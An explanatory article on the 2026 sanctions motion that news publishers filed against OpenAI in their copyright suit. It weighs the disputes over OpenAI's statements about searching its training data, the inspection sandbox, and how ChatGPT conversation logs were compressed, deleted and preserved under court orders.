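# The news publishers' 2026 request for sanctions against OpenAI over evidence in their copyright suit

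## The copyright suit and the request of 9 July 2026

On 9 July 2026 The New York Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked a federal court in Manhattan to impose sanctions on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Sanctions are penalties for breaking a court's orders or the rules of litigation. The publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and their motion concerns what evidence OpenAI kept and deleted in those suits, and what it told the court about its ability to search the evidence it kept.

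In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), Steven Lieberman, Ian Crosby and other lawyers for the publishers allege that OpenAI spent two years telling the publishers and the court that it could not search its training data or stored ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles, although it had already run such searches. They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations it had a duty to keep, continued after a judge ordered it to stop, and then handed over a sample skewed by deletions, substitutions and heavy redaction. They ask the court to limit the evidence and arguments OpenAI can use, require the jury to accept certain facts, and award legal fees. This is one side's case, and the public can check only part of it. The opening pages compare OpenAI's statements to the court with its own witness's sworn testimony from April 2026,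 but the testimony is redacted.

Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, is also a defendant in the Times's suit. The publishers seek no sanctions against Microsoft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), a reprint of the Times's news report. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed Microsoft from another news case, The Intercept's suit, in November 2024, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Must Face Copyright Lawsuit, Judge Cites "Property-Based Harms"*.

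### The suits and the two judges

The New York Times was the first of the publishers to sue. On 27 December 2023 it filed suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles for commercial gain. OpenAI maintains in its running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, that it was in good-faith talks with the paper and learned of the suit by reading about it in the Times.

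Three digital outlets, The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI on 28 February 2024 (Bauder, 2024, *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI*). The Intercept's central claim is narrower than the Times's. It alleges that OpenAI removed the copyright information from its articles before training on them, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids. A judge dismissed similar claims by Raw Story and AlterNet in November 2024, and neither outlet is a party to the July motion. The Daily News and seven sister papers, including the Chicago Tribune, also sued in 2024, as did the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting. Ziff Davis, a digital media publisher, sued in 2025. Court papers refer to the Times, The Intercept, the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis as the news plaintiffs.

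Similar suits were meanwhile running in courts across the country. A panel of US judges, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, can send related federal cases to one court for pretrial work, and it did so with these suits in early April 2025. Its *Transfer Order* (2025) found that the cases share questions of fact and that a single court in New York would suit the parties and witnesses. The Times, the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting had proposed New York as a fallback in case the panel decided to combine the cases. Reporters treated the order as a tactical win for OpenAI, though it put the company before a judge who had already ruled against it on key points. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* (2025), Peter Henderson of Princeton University said that rulings would become more consistent but that plaintiffs would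 get "fewer tries" at finding a winning argument.

The combined docket, case 25-md-3143, also contains suits by authors, including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. They did not join the July motion, but their lawyers were then planning a separate one over the destruction of data on books.

Sidney Stein, the district judge, decides which claims survive. For example, his *Opinion & Order* of 15 December 2025 (Stein, 2025) dismissed two of Ziff Davis's claims and part of a third, and let three others go forward. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge, supervises the exchange of evidence, and parties can object to Stein about her orders. OpenAI did so after Wang (2025) ordered it on 7 November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and Stein affirmed her order on 5 January 2026. Only what these two judges write in their orders counts as a finding, not what lawyers write in their briefs.

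### Fair use, and the two facts it turns on

OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors, and may consider others:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the copier took, and how substantial that part was;
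- the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

OpenAI argues that training a model is "transformative", meaning that it puts the text to a new purpose, and that the result neither replaces the original articles nor harms their market. It cites two rulings of June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which federal judges found the training of AI models highly transformative. Those cases concerned books and other companies' models, and they do not bind Stein. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) notes that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books to settle *Bartz*, the largest copyright settlement so far. OpenAI has since asked Stein to decide the news cases without a trial, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*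 (2026).

The news plaintiffs mainly argue that a chatbot that answers questions about the news competes with the outlets that paid for the reporting and takes their readers. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is no substitute for a Times subscription. Who is right depends partly on facts, and the memorandum names two that the plaintiffs have pursued from the start: how much of their work OpenAI took for training, and how far its models reproduce that work for users. The first bears most directly on the amount taken, and the second on the market, since a reader who can get an article from ChatGPT has less reason to pay for it.

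The Times attached examples of reproduced articles to its complaint. OpenAI answered in January 2024 that such reproduction was "a rare bug", and a month later accused the Times of manipulating its prompts to force it. The examples prove that ChatGPT can reproduce an article, but only records of ordinary use can show how often it does so for ordinary users. Measuring that rate also requires counting the conversations that contain no copied text. Wang accepted that even logs without the publishers' work bear on the fair use defence, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI loses privacy gambit*.

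### Training, regurgitation and grounding

To help keep the technical terms apart, suppose that in March 2021 a newspaper publishes a 1,500-word article about a ferry company that hid engine faults from its inspectors.

A copy of the article may enter OpenAI's training data, the text from which a language model learns. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right fragment more likely next time. What the model learned from the ferry story is stored in the weights, mixed with what it learned from everything else. The finished model does not look up articles in an archive of its training text.

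Two years later, a user types the first sentence of the ferry story and asks ChatGPT to continue. It produces the next four paragraphs with two words changed. This is called regurgitation, which means the model reproduces text from its training data exactly or almost exactly, without a web page to copy from.

Another user asks why the ferries have stopped running. This time the system searches the web, fetches the article from the newspaper's site, and places its text in the model's input next to the question. The model then uses the text to write an answer. This is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It works just as well for a story published that morning, which no model has trained on. The answer might paraphrase the article or copy whole sentences, and either way the user may never visit the newspaper's page.

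These uses leave evidence in different places. To learn whether OpenAI trained on the ferry story, an investigator has to search the training data, and may find the story there even if ChatGPT has never repeated a line of it. Regurgitation and grounding happen in conversations, so the evidence of them is in the output logs, OpenAI's stored records of what users asked ChatGPT and what it answered. A publisher that wants evidence of all these uses needs both the training data and the logs, and OpenAI controls both.

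Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit that deals with this imbalance. Each side must hand over relevant evidence that the other asks for, answer written questions, and make witnesses available for depositions, which are pretrial interviews under oath. Once a party knows of a suit, it must also stop routinely deleting relevant material. Discovery depends heavily on honest answers, because the side that asks usually cannot see what the other side has. If a company says it cannot run a search, its opponent will negotiate for something less, and the judge may accept less too. The news plaintiffs claim this happened to them.

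The Times's first requests, of 23 February 2024, were for documents on the use of its articles in training and a list of every data sample in the training datasets. Requests for output logs followed in May and June of that year. In a joint letter to Stein of 18 March 2026, *In Re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litig* (2026), lawyers for all parties counted more than a million documents exchanged and more than 180 depositions. Those totals cover the authors' cases as well as the news cases, and exclude source code and the largest stores of data.

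### What the two sides said

Crosby, lead counsel for the Times, told the paper's reporters that OpenAI "lied" to the plaintiffs, the public and the court. Lieberman, who represents the Daily News and its sister papers, described the motion as a request to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence". OpenAI answered the same day, as Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) shows. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the allegations "blatantly false" and said that the Times's case was weakening and that the paper was trying to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

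The court dismissed several of the Times's claims in April 2025, according to OpenAI's list of rulings, so the case had indeed shrunk. That has little to do with whether OpenAI described its search tools truthfully. Privacy is a reason to withhold conversations, but it doesn't settle that question either.

Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco who has not announced a side in the case, told the Times that a sanctions motion is unusual because it forces a judge to settle the disagreement and "makes the judge get down in the mud".

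OpenAI formally responded in mid-August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on its productions. It argued that the publishers had based the motion on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterisation of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

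The Times has spent heavily too. By July 2026 its financial filings showed more than $28 million in costs from lawsuits against AI companies, O'Brien and Noveck reported. That total includes a separate suit against the AI company Perplexity, so the Times has spent less than that on the OpenAI case, by an undisclosed amount. The fees the publishers want from OpenAI would cover only part of the spending on that case, the cost of getting evidence that they argue OpenAI improperly withheld.

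### From complaint to motion

The main dates come from the memorandum, except where an entry names an order or a news report.

- 27 December 2023: The Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft.
- 23 January 2024: The Times writes to OpenAI about its duty to preserve records of user requests and model outputs.
- 23 February 2024: The Times serves its first discovery requests.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI tells the court that it has no tools for searching its training data efficiently. The court has it set up a sandbox, a closed computer environment where the plaintiffs can inspect the data themselves.
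- 13 January 2025: The news plaintiffs ask the court to make OpenAI preserve its output logs.
- Early April 2025: The judicial panel combines the suits in New York.
- 13 May 2025: Wang issues the preservation order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), which tells OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete.
- 9 October 2025: The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ends that continuing duty, on terms the two sides had agreed.
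- 7 November 2025: Wang orders OpenAI to produce the sample of 20 million conversations.
- 15 December 2025: OpenAI produces the sample with some 19 billion redactions. It supplies a less redacted version on 22 January 2026.
- 27 and 28 January 2026: The news plaintiffs question Vincent Monaco, the employee whom OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf.
- 9 March 2026: Wang orders OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs and puts off a decision on an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).
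- 7 April 2026: Wang finds that Monaco came unprepared and that objections by OpenAI's counsel impeded the questioning, as Varona (2026), in *OpenAI Witness Was Unprepared In IP MDL Depo, Judge Finds*, reported. She allows another three and a half hours.
- 8 April 2026: Monaco testifies again.
- 9 July 2026: The news plaintiffs file the motion for sanctions.

The list omits the date fact discovery closed because the plaintiffs' brief is inconsistent about it. Their lawyers place Monaco's second deposition six weeks after the close, which implies about 25 February 2026. Elsewhere they write that two months remained on 15 December 2025, which implies mid-February, and in a third passage they describe 22 January as a week before the end. The third version cannot be right, at least for the final deadline, because Whitford (2026), in *OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US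 discovery closes*, wrote on 11 February that the close was still ahead. The second half of February fits best. Some work continued after the close. In their letter of 18 March the parties called fact discovery "nearly completed", with a few depositions and Wang's March order outstanding, and OpenAI was still producing conversations on 28 May.

The discrepancy matters a little for the motion because the plaintiffs complain in part that usable evidence reached them too late to do anything with it. If fact discovery closed in late February, they had the less redacted sample for about a month before the close, rather than the week stated in one part of their brief.

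## Whether OpenAI could search its training data

The earliest statement the publishers call false is OpenAI's answer of 12 September 2024 about searching its training data. The dispute arose from the Times's document requests of February 2024, one of which asked for documents showing how much of the Times's content the training datasets and models contained, and in what form.

According to the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions*, OpenAI offered to let the Times inspect the pretraining data for the models behind ChatGPT (the bulk text from which a model first learns) once the two sides had agreed on rules. The Times would have to find its own articles in the data, because OpenAI did not offer to search for them. OpenAI later defended this offer under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a party open its records for inspection as it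 ordinarily keeps them.

### The hearing of 12 September 2024

The two sides had negotiated for months before the hearing. That day, Wang heard a motion from the authors, whose suits were running alongside the news cases. They wanted OpenAI to admit or deny, for each of their works, that it was in the training data.

OpenAI replied that it did "not currently have tools to search" the datasets "efficiently". It said a search would take a very long time, whichever side ran it. It proposed that the plaintiffs search the data themselves in a sandbox, which Wang called a "very, very tightly controlled environment". By the publishers' account, Wang asked why it would be "more efficient, more practical, and save resources" for the plaintiffs to do the searching. She then ordered the sandbox and told the parties to keep discussing how to equip it.

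The publishers write that Wang took OpenAI at its word that it had not searched for this information itself and that searching would be as cumbersome for OpenAI as for the publishers. The words they quote support the second point but include no statement that OpenAI had never searched.

### How to find an article in hundreds of terabytes

Whether OpenAI's answer was fair depends partly on how hard such a search is. OpenAI estimated that the collection contains several hundred terabytes of unstructured text. One terabyte holds very roughly 170 million articles of 1,000 words each.

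The simplest method is exact matching, in which a program reads the whole collection and records every place a given phrase appears. If the collection were 300 terabytes and one machine read a gigabyte per second, a single pass would take about three and a half days. A hundred machines could do it in under an hour. The program can check for many phrases as it reads, so searching for more articles need not require more passes.

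Exact matching fails when the text differs even slightly, though. A copy of a news article may be missing its headline, include a line from a website's menu, or have straight quotation marks instead of curly ones. A program searching for the whole article, character by character, would miss that copy.

Matching shorter pieces solves much of this problem. An n-gram is a run of n words in a row, so a 4-gram is a run of four. Take two sentences about the ferry company from the earlier example:

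- The ferry company hid engine faults from its inspectors for three years.
- Records show the company hid engine faults from its inspectors until March.

Each sentence has 12 words and therefore nine 4-grams, one starting at each of the first nine words. The sentences begin and end differently but share four 4-grams: "company hid engine faults", "hid engine faults from", "engine faults from its" and "faults from its inspectors". So four of the nine 4-grams in the first sentence, or 44%, also occur in the second.

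The result depends heavily on n. The longest run of words the two sentences share is seven, so a search for 8-grams would find nothing. A search for 2-grams would match "from its", which appears in many texts unrelated to ferries. Whoever runs the search has to choose n and decide how many matches count as a copy. No setting will catch a thorough paraphrase, because it keeps the facts but changes the words.

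The same article may also appear in the collection many times, as a newspaper's original, a syndicated version and a copy on a blog. Engineers can find such near-duplicates without comparing every document with every other. They reduce each document to a short numerical fingerprint, computed from its n-grams so that similar documents tend to get similar fingerprints, and then compare the fingerprints. Developers of language models commonly do this to remove repeated text before training.

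The time and computing power a search takes depend mostly on whether an index exists. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the places where each word or n-gram occurs. Building one requires reading through all the text once and a great deal of storage, but afterwards a lookup can take a fraction of a second. Without an index, each new search requires reading all the text again.

Searching takes less computing when the searcher knows in advance which articles to look for. An engineer can index the articles and compare the training data against that index in a single pass. OpenAI counted nearly 20 million works in the publishers' claims. At 1,000 words each, they would take up about 120 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The publishers said they had given OpenAI the titles, authors, web addresses and full texts.

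These are round numbers, and the real cost would depend on how OpenAI stored its files. Engineers would also have to write the program, test it and remove false matches. Still, a company could truthfully say that it had no efficient search tool, meaning a ready index, and yet be able to run a thorough search in days or weeks. OpenAI (2025) told Wang in a letter of 14 November 2025 that it had itself proposed n-gram matching as a way to pick out relevant ChatGPT conversations.

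### The sandbox

The sandbox was in a single room in San Francisco, where OpenAI supplied laptops. The law firms for the Times and the Daily News group had no offices in the city, so lawyers and experts flew in.

The News Plaintiffs and OpenAI gave their accounts of the first three weeks in a joint letter to Wang on 1 November 2024. OpenAI objected to the name "sandbox" and wrote that there wasn't one. It said it had copied hundreds of terabytes of training data into a file system for the plaintiffs' exclusive use and built a powerful virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) to search it. It said it had also installed hundreds of software tools and tens of gigabytes of the plaintiffs' own data. Teams from the authors' cases and the Raw Story suit also used the inspection facilities.

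The publishers said searching the data was slow and expensive. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, which cut them off from the data for many hours. They said OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had sent in advance, installed other packages late or incorrectly, and shut down searches in progress. By then, their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the sandbox and were "nowhere near done".

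OpenAI blamed the disruptions on the publishers' consultants, who it said had overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches. It wrote that the other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly and that the disruptions stopped once the publishers' team followed its advice on managing the machine's resources. It also complained about hundreds of requests for irrelevant software, including map and audio tools and some programs that did not exist.

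Both accounts could be largely true. Badly written searches can crash a shared file system, and people new to the system are more likely to write them. This is one reason it matters who does the searching. OpenAI's engineers knew how the data was laid out, while the publishers' experts had to learn it on site, using software that OpenAI had to approve.

The sides also disagreed about who was responsible for the delay in inspecting the data over the summer of 2024. OpenAI said it had made the data available in early June and that the publishers did not come to inspect it until October. The publishers replied that OpenAI would not allow an inspection without an agreed protocol, which it accepted only on 4 October, and that they gave notice of their inspection two business days later. OpenAI countered that the final protocol was effectively the one it had offered months before.

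The searches worked despite the difficulties. The publishers told Wang that they had already found millions of their works in the training data. OpenAI referred to "millions of hits", which may not be the same, because one article can produce many hits if the collection holds several copies of it or if the program counts each matching passage separately. Within a month of starting, the publishers had evidence of copying on a very large scale, but they did not have a complete count.

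The publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to identify and admit which of their works it had used to train each of eight families of models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. They said they would need far less from the inspection if OpenAI admitted to training on all or the vast majority of their works.

OpenAI answered that the request was premature. The publishers had just served requests for admission, which are statements that the other side must admit or deny, and OpenAI's replies were not due for another three weeks. OpenAI counted almost 500 million answers to give, or about 25 for each work. That number mostly reflects how the lawyers drafted the requests. Instead of answering each one by hand, OpenAI could produce a table of works and datasets with one matching run, and its records of which datasets went into which model could supply much of the rest.

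### The erasure of 14 November 2024

On 14 November, two weeks after the joint letter, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results that the publishers had stored on one of their two virtual machines. In a letter to Wang quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the publishers said OpenAI had recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure or the original file names. They said that without those, they could not use the results to work out where their articles had gone into OpenAI's models, and that their experts and lawyers had to redo a week's work. They added that they had "no reason to believe" OpenAI had erased the material on purpose.

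OpenAI's lawyers had called the erasure a "glitch", according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit*, which reported that the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching. That is very unlikely to be the total for the whole inspection, since 27 person-days of eight hours come to 216 hours.

OpenAI gave the court its account in a letter on 22 November. According to OpenAI's summary of the letter on its website, the Times had asked for a change to one machine's setup, and the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary cache drive. Cache drives are for short-term working files, and OpenAI says the Times was wrongly using this one to store its searches. It maintains that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reported the same explanation, along with the publishers'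 complaint that the loss had cost them time and money.

Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) described the question for Wang as whether the change had deleted evidence or merely reformatted it. Both sides accept that the folder structure disappeared and that the publishers had to repeat searches. They disagree about who was at fault and whether folders and file names count as data.

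A list of matching articles is much less useful if nobody can tell which dataset the matches came from. But if OpenAI's explanation is correct, its engineers are much less to blame, and the publishers did not allege intent. The training data also survived. The publishers lost their own work on it, which they could redo at some expense. This differs from the deletion of ChatGPT conversations, which no one can search again.

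In their 2026 memorandum, the publishers repeat the sentence about OpenAI's engineers erasing the programs and results, but in that account they leave out both the partial recovery and the concession about intent. They make better use of the episode with the point they drew from it in 2024, that OpenAI "is in the best position to search its own datasets", which holds regardless of who caused the erasure.

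### Negotiated searches and the datasets of June 2025

According to the joint letter, OpenAI offered in about mid-October 2024, roughly five weeks after the hearing, to take over some of the publishers' "more defined searches". It complained that the publishers had not sent the information it needed to begin. According to the memorandum, the publishers spent another three months after the erasure negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

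These talks weaken any claim that OpenAI could not search the data at all, but they do not show that searching was easy. A company may be able to run a few well-defined searches and still lack a tool that could check 20 million articles against every dataset.

The publishers had also found datasets in OpenAI's documents and source code that were linked to Project Giraffe, its internal work on regurgitation. They wrote to ask about these datasets on 12 February 2025. The description of the datasets is redacted in the public copy of the memorandum. A chart of the parties' disputes recorded OpenAI's position on 13 February that the Giraffe tool the publishers had identified did not work in a way that matched their request.

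OpenAI went further in a letter of 19 March 2025, writing that it had no "existing tool or mechanism" that could search for "News Plaintiffs' intellectual property". The publishers cite this mainly in connection with ChatGPT conversations, but the wording is much less guarded than OpenAI's September statement and drops the word "efficiently". OpenAI could still defend the claim as literally true, since software can search for strings of words but can't recognise intellectual property as such. That defence is weak if OpenAI had a tool that searched for the text of Times articles, because that was obviously what the publishers wanted.

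In June 2025, after further talks, OpenAI produced some of the Giraffe datasets and withheld others. The public copy of the memorandum redacts the name and most of the description of those it produced. The publishers say that without a clear answer from OpenAI, they could not evaluate the datasets with confidence or tell what OpenAI had used them for. On 31 July they gave notice that they wanted a corporate representative to testify on the subject, and they say that no prepared witness did so until April 2026.

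This complaint has merit because the files alone might not show what a dataset of news articles is. It could be raw training text, a list of articles for a filter to block, or the results of a search through a much larger collection. Only search results would show that OpenAI had already done what the publishers were asking for.

### What "efficiently" can bear

The publishers' memorandum sometimes describes OpenAI as claiming outright that it could not search its training data. In the September 2024 statements the memorandum quotes, however, OpenAI said only that it lacked tools to search "efficiently" and that the job would be slow. In the November letter, OpenAI similarly wrote that it "cannot easily identify" the publishers' content. Neither statement rules out an earlier search.

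An earlier search would contradict the September statement if OpenAI had a working tool that could cover the relevant datasets at reasonable cost, but not if engineers had searched only a small part of the data or spent months on a single run. The publishers allege that OpenAI built tools to search its training datasets for their content, and had them by the time the publishers sued. The details of how those tools worked are largely redacted, so the public cannot tell how much data they covered or how long a run took.

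The difference between the authors' works at issue in the September motion and the news covered by the alleged searches does little to help OpenAI. An n-gram program works the same way on a novel as on a newspaper article, provided it has the text to look for. But the results of a search for news would not show whether the training data contained the authors' books, which might be in datasets that the earlier searches did not cover.

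The publishers' better argument concerns searches OpenAI may already have run, and it doesn't depend on the meaning of "efficiently". Their first request was for documents about the use of Times content in training. If OpenAI had already searched its datasets for Times articles, the records of that search would seem to be clearly covered by the request. Unless it had a valid ground for withholding them, such as legal privilege, OpenAI could have produced them without a new search or a sandbox. A party that truthfully tells a judge a new search would be slow can still mislead her by not mentioning that it has the results of an earlier one. Wang was deciding who should do the searching, and knowing about earlier searches could well have changed her decision.

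In its August 2026 opposition, OpenAI called its productions among the "largest, most complex, and unprecedented" in American litigation, MLex reported. The productions were large, and the joint letter shows that OpenAI did substantial work to make the inspection possible. But its work on the sandbox does not answer the charge that a simpler route existed and OpenAI did not disclose it.

The memorandum's account of the September hearing cites no order finding OpenAI's statement false. Even if Wang found it false, the harm would be mostly lost time and money, because the publishers did get access to the data and found millions of matches. The motion therefore treats the inspections mainly as a source of lawyers' and experts' fees.

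## How ChatGPT conversations were stored, compressed and deleted

The publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them.

### From the chat window to offline storage

OpenAI saves conversations on its consumer plans (ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro) unless the user chooses otherwise, partly so that users can return to them. According to the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions*, the logs first go into "30-day tables", which OpenAI can search. OpenAI then either deletes the logs or compresses them for longer storage. In a sworn declaration of August 2025, Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's corporate representative, called the compressed archive the company's "primary offline storage system". He said he knew of no earlier effort that had succeeded in extracting individual conversations from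 it.

Compression makes text smaller by replacing repeated patterns with shorter codes. A program can recover every word, but it normally has to decompress the text before searching it for a phrase. If the archive is offline, engineers must also copy the files back to a system that can process them. In May 2025 OpenAI said it had more than 60 billion stored records. If records averaged five kilobytes, or roughly 800 words, the archive would expand to about 300 terabytes, which is comparable to the size of the training data.

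What happens to a log depends on where it came from.

| Type of log | What OpenAI ordinarily does | What remains of older logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | Keeps them searchable for about 30 days, then compresses them | They exist but are hard to search |
| Temporary Chat | Purges them within 30 days | Gone, except those saved under the 2025 preservation order |
| Chats that users delete | Purges them within 30 days of the deletion | Gone, with the same exception |
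| API logs | Removes them after 30 days | Almost all gone, with the same exception |
| Enterprise ChatGPT logs | Says it does not possess or control them | Not in OpenAI's hands, by its account |

In Temporary Chat, a conversation disappears from the user's view once it is closed. Other companies use the API to build OpenAI's models into their own software. API customers cannot ask OpenAI to delete a particular log, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an objection filed with Judge Stein on 3 June 2025, but some can arrange for OpenAI to retain nothing.

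The memorandum often uses the phrase "deleted or compressed" as if the two had the same effect. They may have had much the same effect on the publishers' experts while discovery lasted, but a compressed conversation can still become evidence. Monaco's August declaration describes retrieving and decompressing conversations to build the sample of 20 million, which OpenAI eventually produced. Purged chats cannot be retrieved this way, and OpenAI has told the court that it cannot recover conversations deleted at users' direction.

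The share of conversations that OpenAI deleted is not public. The company gave the publishers a figure for the period from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 to late March 2025, but it is redacted in the memorandum. OpenAI's lawyers had earlier told the court that the company had not retained a "fraction" of consumer conversations. Judge Wang noted in a footnote that they did not say what "fraction" meant.

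### When the duty to preserve began

A company's duty to preserve evidence can begin before a lawsuit, once it should know that the evidence may matter in one. OpenAI's duty began no later than 27 December 2023, when the Times sued. It is less clear how much OpenAI had to keep, and both sides cite a 2003 ruling, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, on that question. The publishers quote a passage that a company must suspend routine destruction and put a "litigation hold" in place. OpenAI quotes another, that the duty does not extend to "every e-mail or electronic document". The two passages are compatible, since the federal rules require reasonable steps, and courts judge what is reasonable partly by weighing the burden of preserving evidence against its value.

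The Times wrote to OpenAI on 23 January 2024 to remind it of its duty to preserve evidence, including user requests and "output generated by the Models", such as output that repeated training material. OpenAI replied on 29 February that keeping all ChatGPT inputs and outputs indefinitely would be "inappropriate, overly burdensome, not proportional, and not feasible". OpenAI says that it described its retention practices in that reply and that the Times did not respond or object until December 2024, after a second letter in November.

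The publishers gave a different account in May 2025, writing that they had learned of the practices "for the first time" on 15 November 2024. OpenAI called this "unequivocally false". The publishers' memorandum cites an email from the Times to OpenAI dated 5 March 2024, five days after OpenAI's letter, but does not describe what the email said. If the email was a reply to the letter, OpenAI is wrong to say it never got one.

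OpenAI's letter makes it harder to argue that the company concealed its deletions, at least from the Times. The Center for Investigative Reporting described OpenAI's retention policy in its June 2024 complaint. But telling an opponent about a deletion policy does not make the policy lawful, and either OpenAI or the Times could have asked the court for a ruling in early 2024.

On 13 January 2025 the Times and the Daily News group asked Wang to order OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including logs containing their content. OpenAI replied three days later that it lacked the "preexisting technological functionality" to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' work. This left a choice between preserving every conversation and leaving OpenAI's retention practices unchanged.

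At a hearing on 22 January, Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked whether OpenAI could set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete, or make them anonymous, and wanted to know the legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI's lawyers said they were reluctant to accept an order to keep everything, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

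Because the judge had considered and rejected a demand that OpenAI keep all the logs, the publishers will find it harder to portray its deletions between 22 January and 13 May 2025 as defiance. OpenAI still had a general duty to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence during those months. The refusal does not help OpenAI defend the deletions of 2024 or those after 13 May 2025.

### The order of 13 May 2025

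On 31 March 2025 OpenAI told the publishers how many consumer conversations it had not kept since the Times sued. Lillian Dai, a consultant working for the publishers, compared those counts with OpenAI's records of the conversations it still had. Her declaration is attached to *Request for Permission to File Supplemental Letter Regarding News Plaintiffs' Motion* (2025), filed by Rothwell Figg, the law firm that represents the Daily News group. She reported on the share deleted in the month after the Times sued, and on changes in late October 2024 and early January, but her findings are redacted.

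The publishers suggested that OpenAI had deleted conversations in response to events in the lawsuit. In a letter to Wang of 14 May, OpenAI (2025) called this false and said it had deleted conversations only under its longstanding practices. It attributed the changes to another cause, which is redacted in the public copy, and complained that the publishers had focused on an unusual period shortly before New Year's Day 2024. The evidence for both the publishers' accusation and OpenAI's denial has been removed from the public versions.

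On 30 April, Stein ordered all parties to take "reasonable steps to preserve all evidence that may be relevant". The publishers' lawyers wrote to OpenAI that day asking it to stop deleting logs immediately. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the company was already taking reasonable steps, and pointed to a footnote in which Stein had expressly left the dispute over output logs unresolved.

Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025 directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied "on a going forward basis" until she ruled otherwise, and it covered deletions requested by users or required by privacy laws. She explained that OpenAI had not said in its latest responses whether it had set aside the data users wanted deleted, or would do so without an order, and that the volume of deleted conversations appeared significant from the publishers' letter.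 The same day, in her *Amended Order* (Wang, 2025), she called a conference for 27 May on "potential spoliation motions".

The order's wording did not cover conversations OpenAI had already purged. It applied to data that OpenAI would otherwise delete, and moving a conversation into a compressed archive is not obviously deletion. The publishers can argue that compression breached the general duty to keep evidence in usable form, but the order is a much weaker basis for challenging compression.

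### OpenAI's case against the order

OpenAI made its fullest defence in a brief of 23 May 2025, arguing that people give ChatGPT household budgets, wedding vows and confidential business plans partly because they can delete them later (OpenAI, 2025). In its earlier letter, it gave the example of a user who wants to erase a conversation about a relative's health or immigration status. These users have no part in the lawsuit, and OpenAI said that overriding their choices would break its promises to them and complicate its compliance with privacy laws in many countries.

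One user, the company Spark Innovations, tried to join the case to protect its trade secrets, but Wang denied its motion on procedural grounds. OpenAI also quoted editorials in which the Times and the Chicago Tribune had said people should have control over their personal data. The quotations are embarrassing for the publishers but have little bearing on what OpenAI had to preserve.

OpenAI compared the publishers' demand to making Google stop every Gmail user from deleting email because someone might have sent a copied article. The comparison has some force on scale and intrusion, but ChatGPT writes the outputs that the publishers say infringe their copyrights, while Gmail carries messages that people write. The logs would therefore be direct evidence of the alleged infringement. Wang's *Order* of 16 May 2025 stated that the relevance of the output logs as a whole was not in dispute.

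OpenAI disputed the relevance of the deleted conversations. It had retained tens of billions of others, far more than any expert could read, and said a sample of those would be enough. It also cited the publishers' estimate that 0.006% of the data might be relevant, though 0.006% of 60 billion records is still 3.6 million conversations.

The argument about sampling depends on whether deleted conversations resemble the retained ones. At the January hearing, Wang imagined a user who finds a way to get Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes everything. If 1 in 10,000 retained chats and 5 in 10,000 deleted chats contained a copied article, and a tenth of all chats were deleted, the true overall rate would be 1.4 in 10,000. An expert who sampled only the retained chats would find 1 in 10,000 and underestimate the overall rate by more than a quarter.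 If retained and deleted chats had the same rate, the deletions would not bias the estimate.

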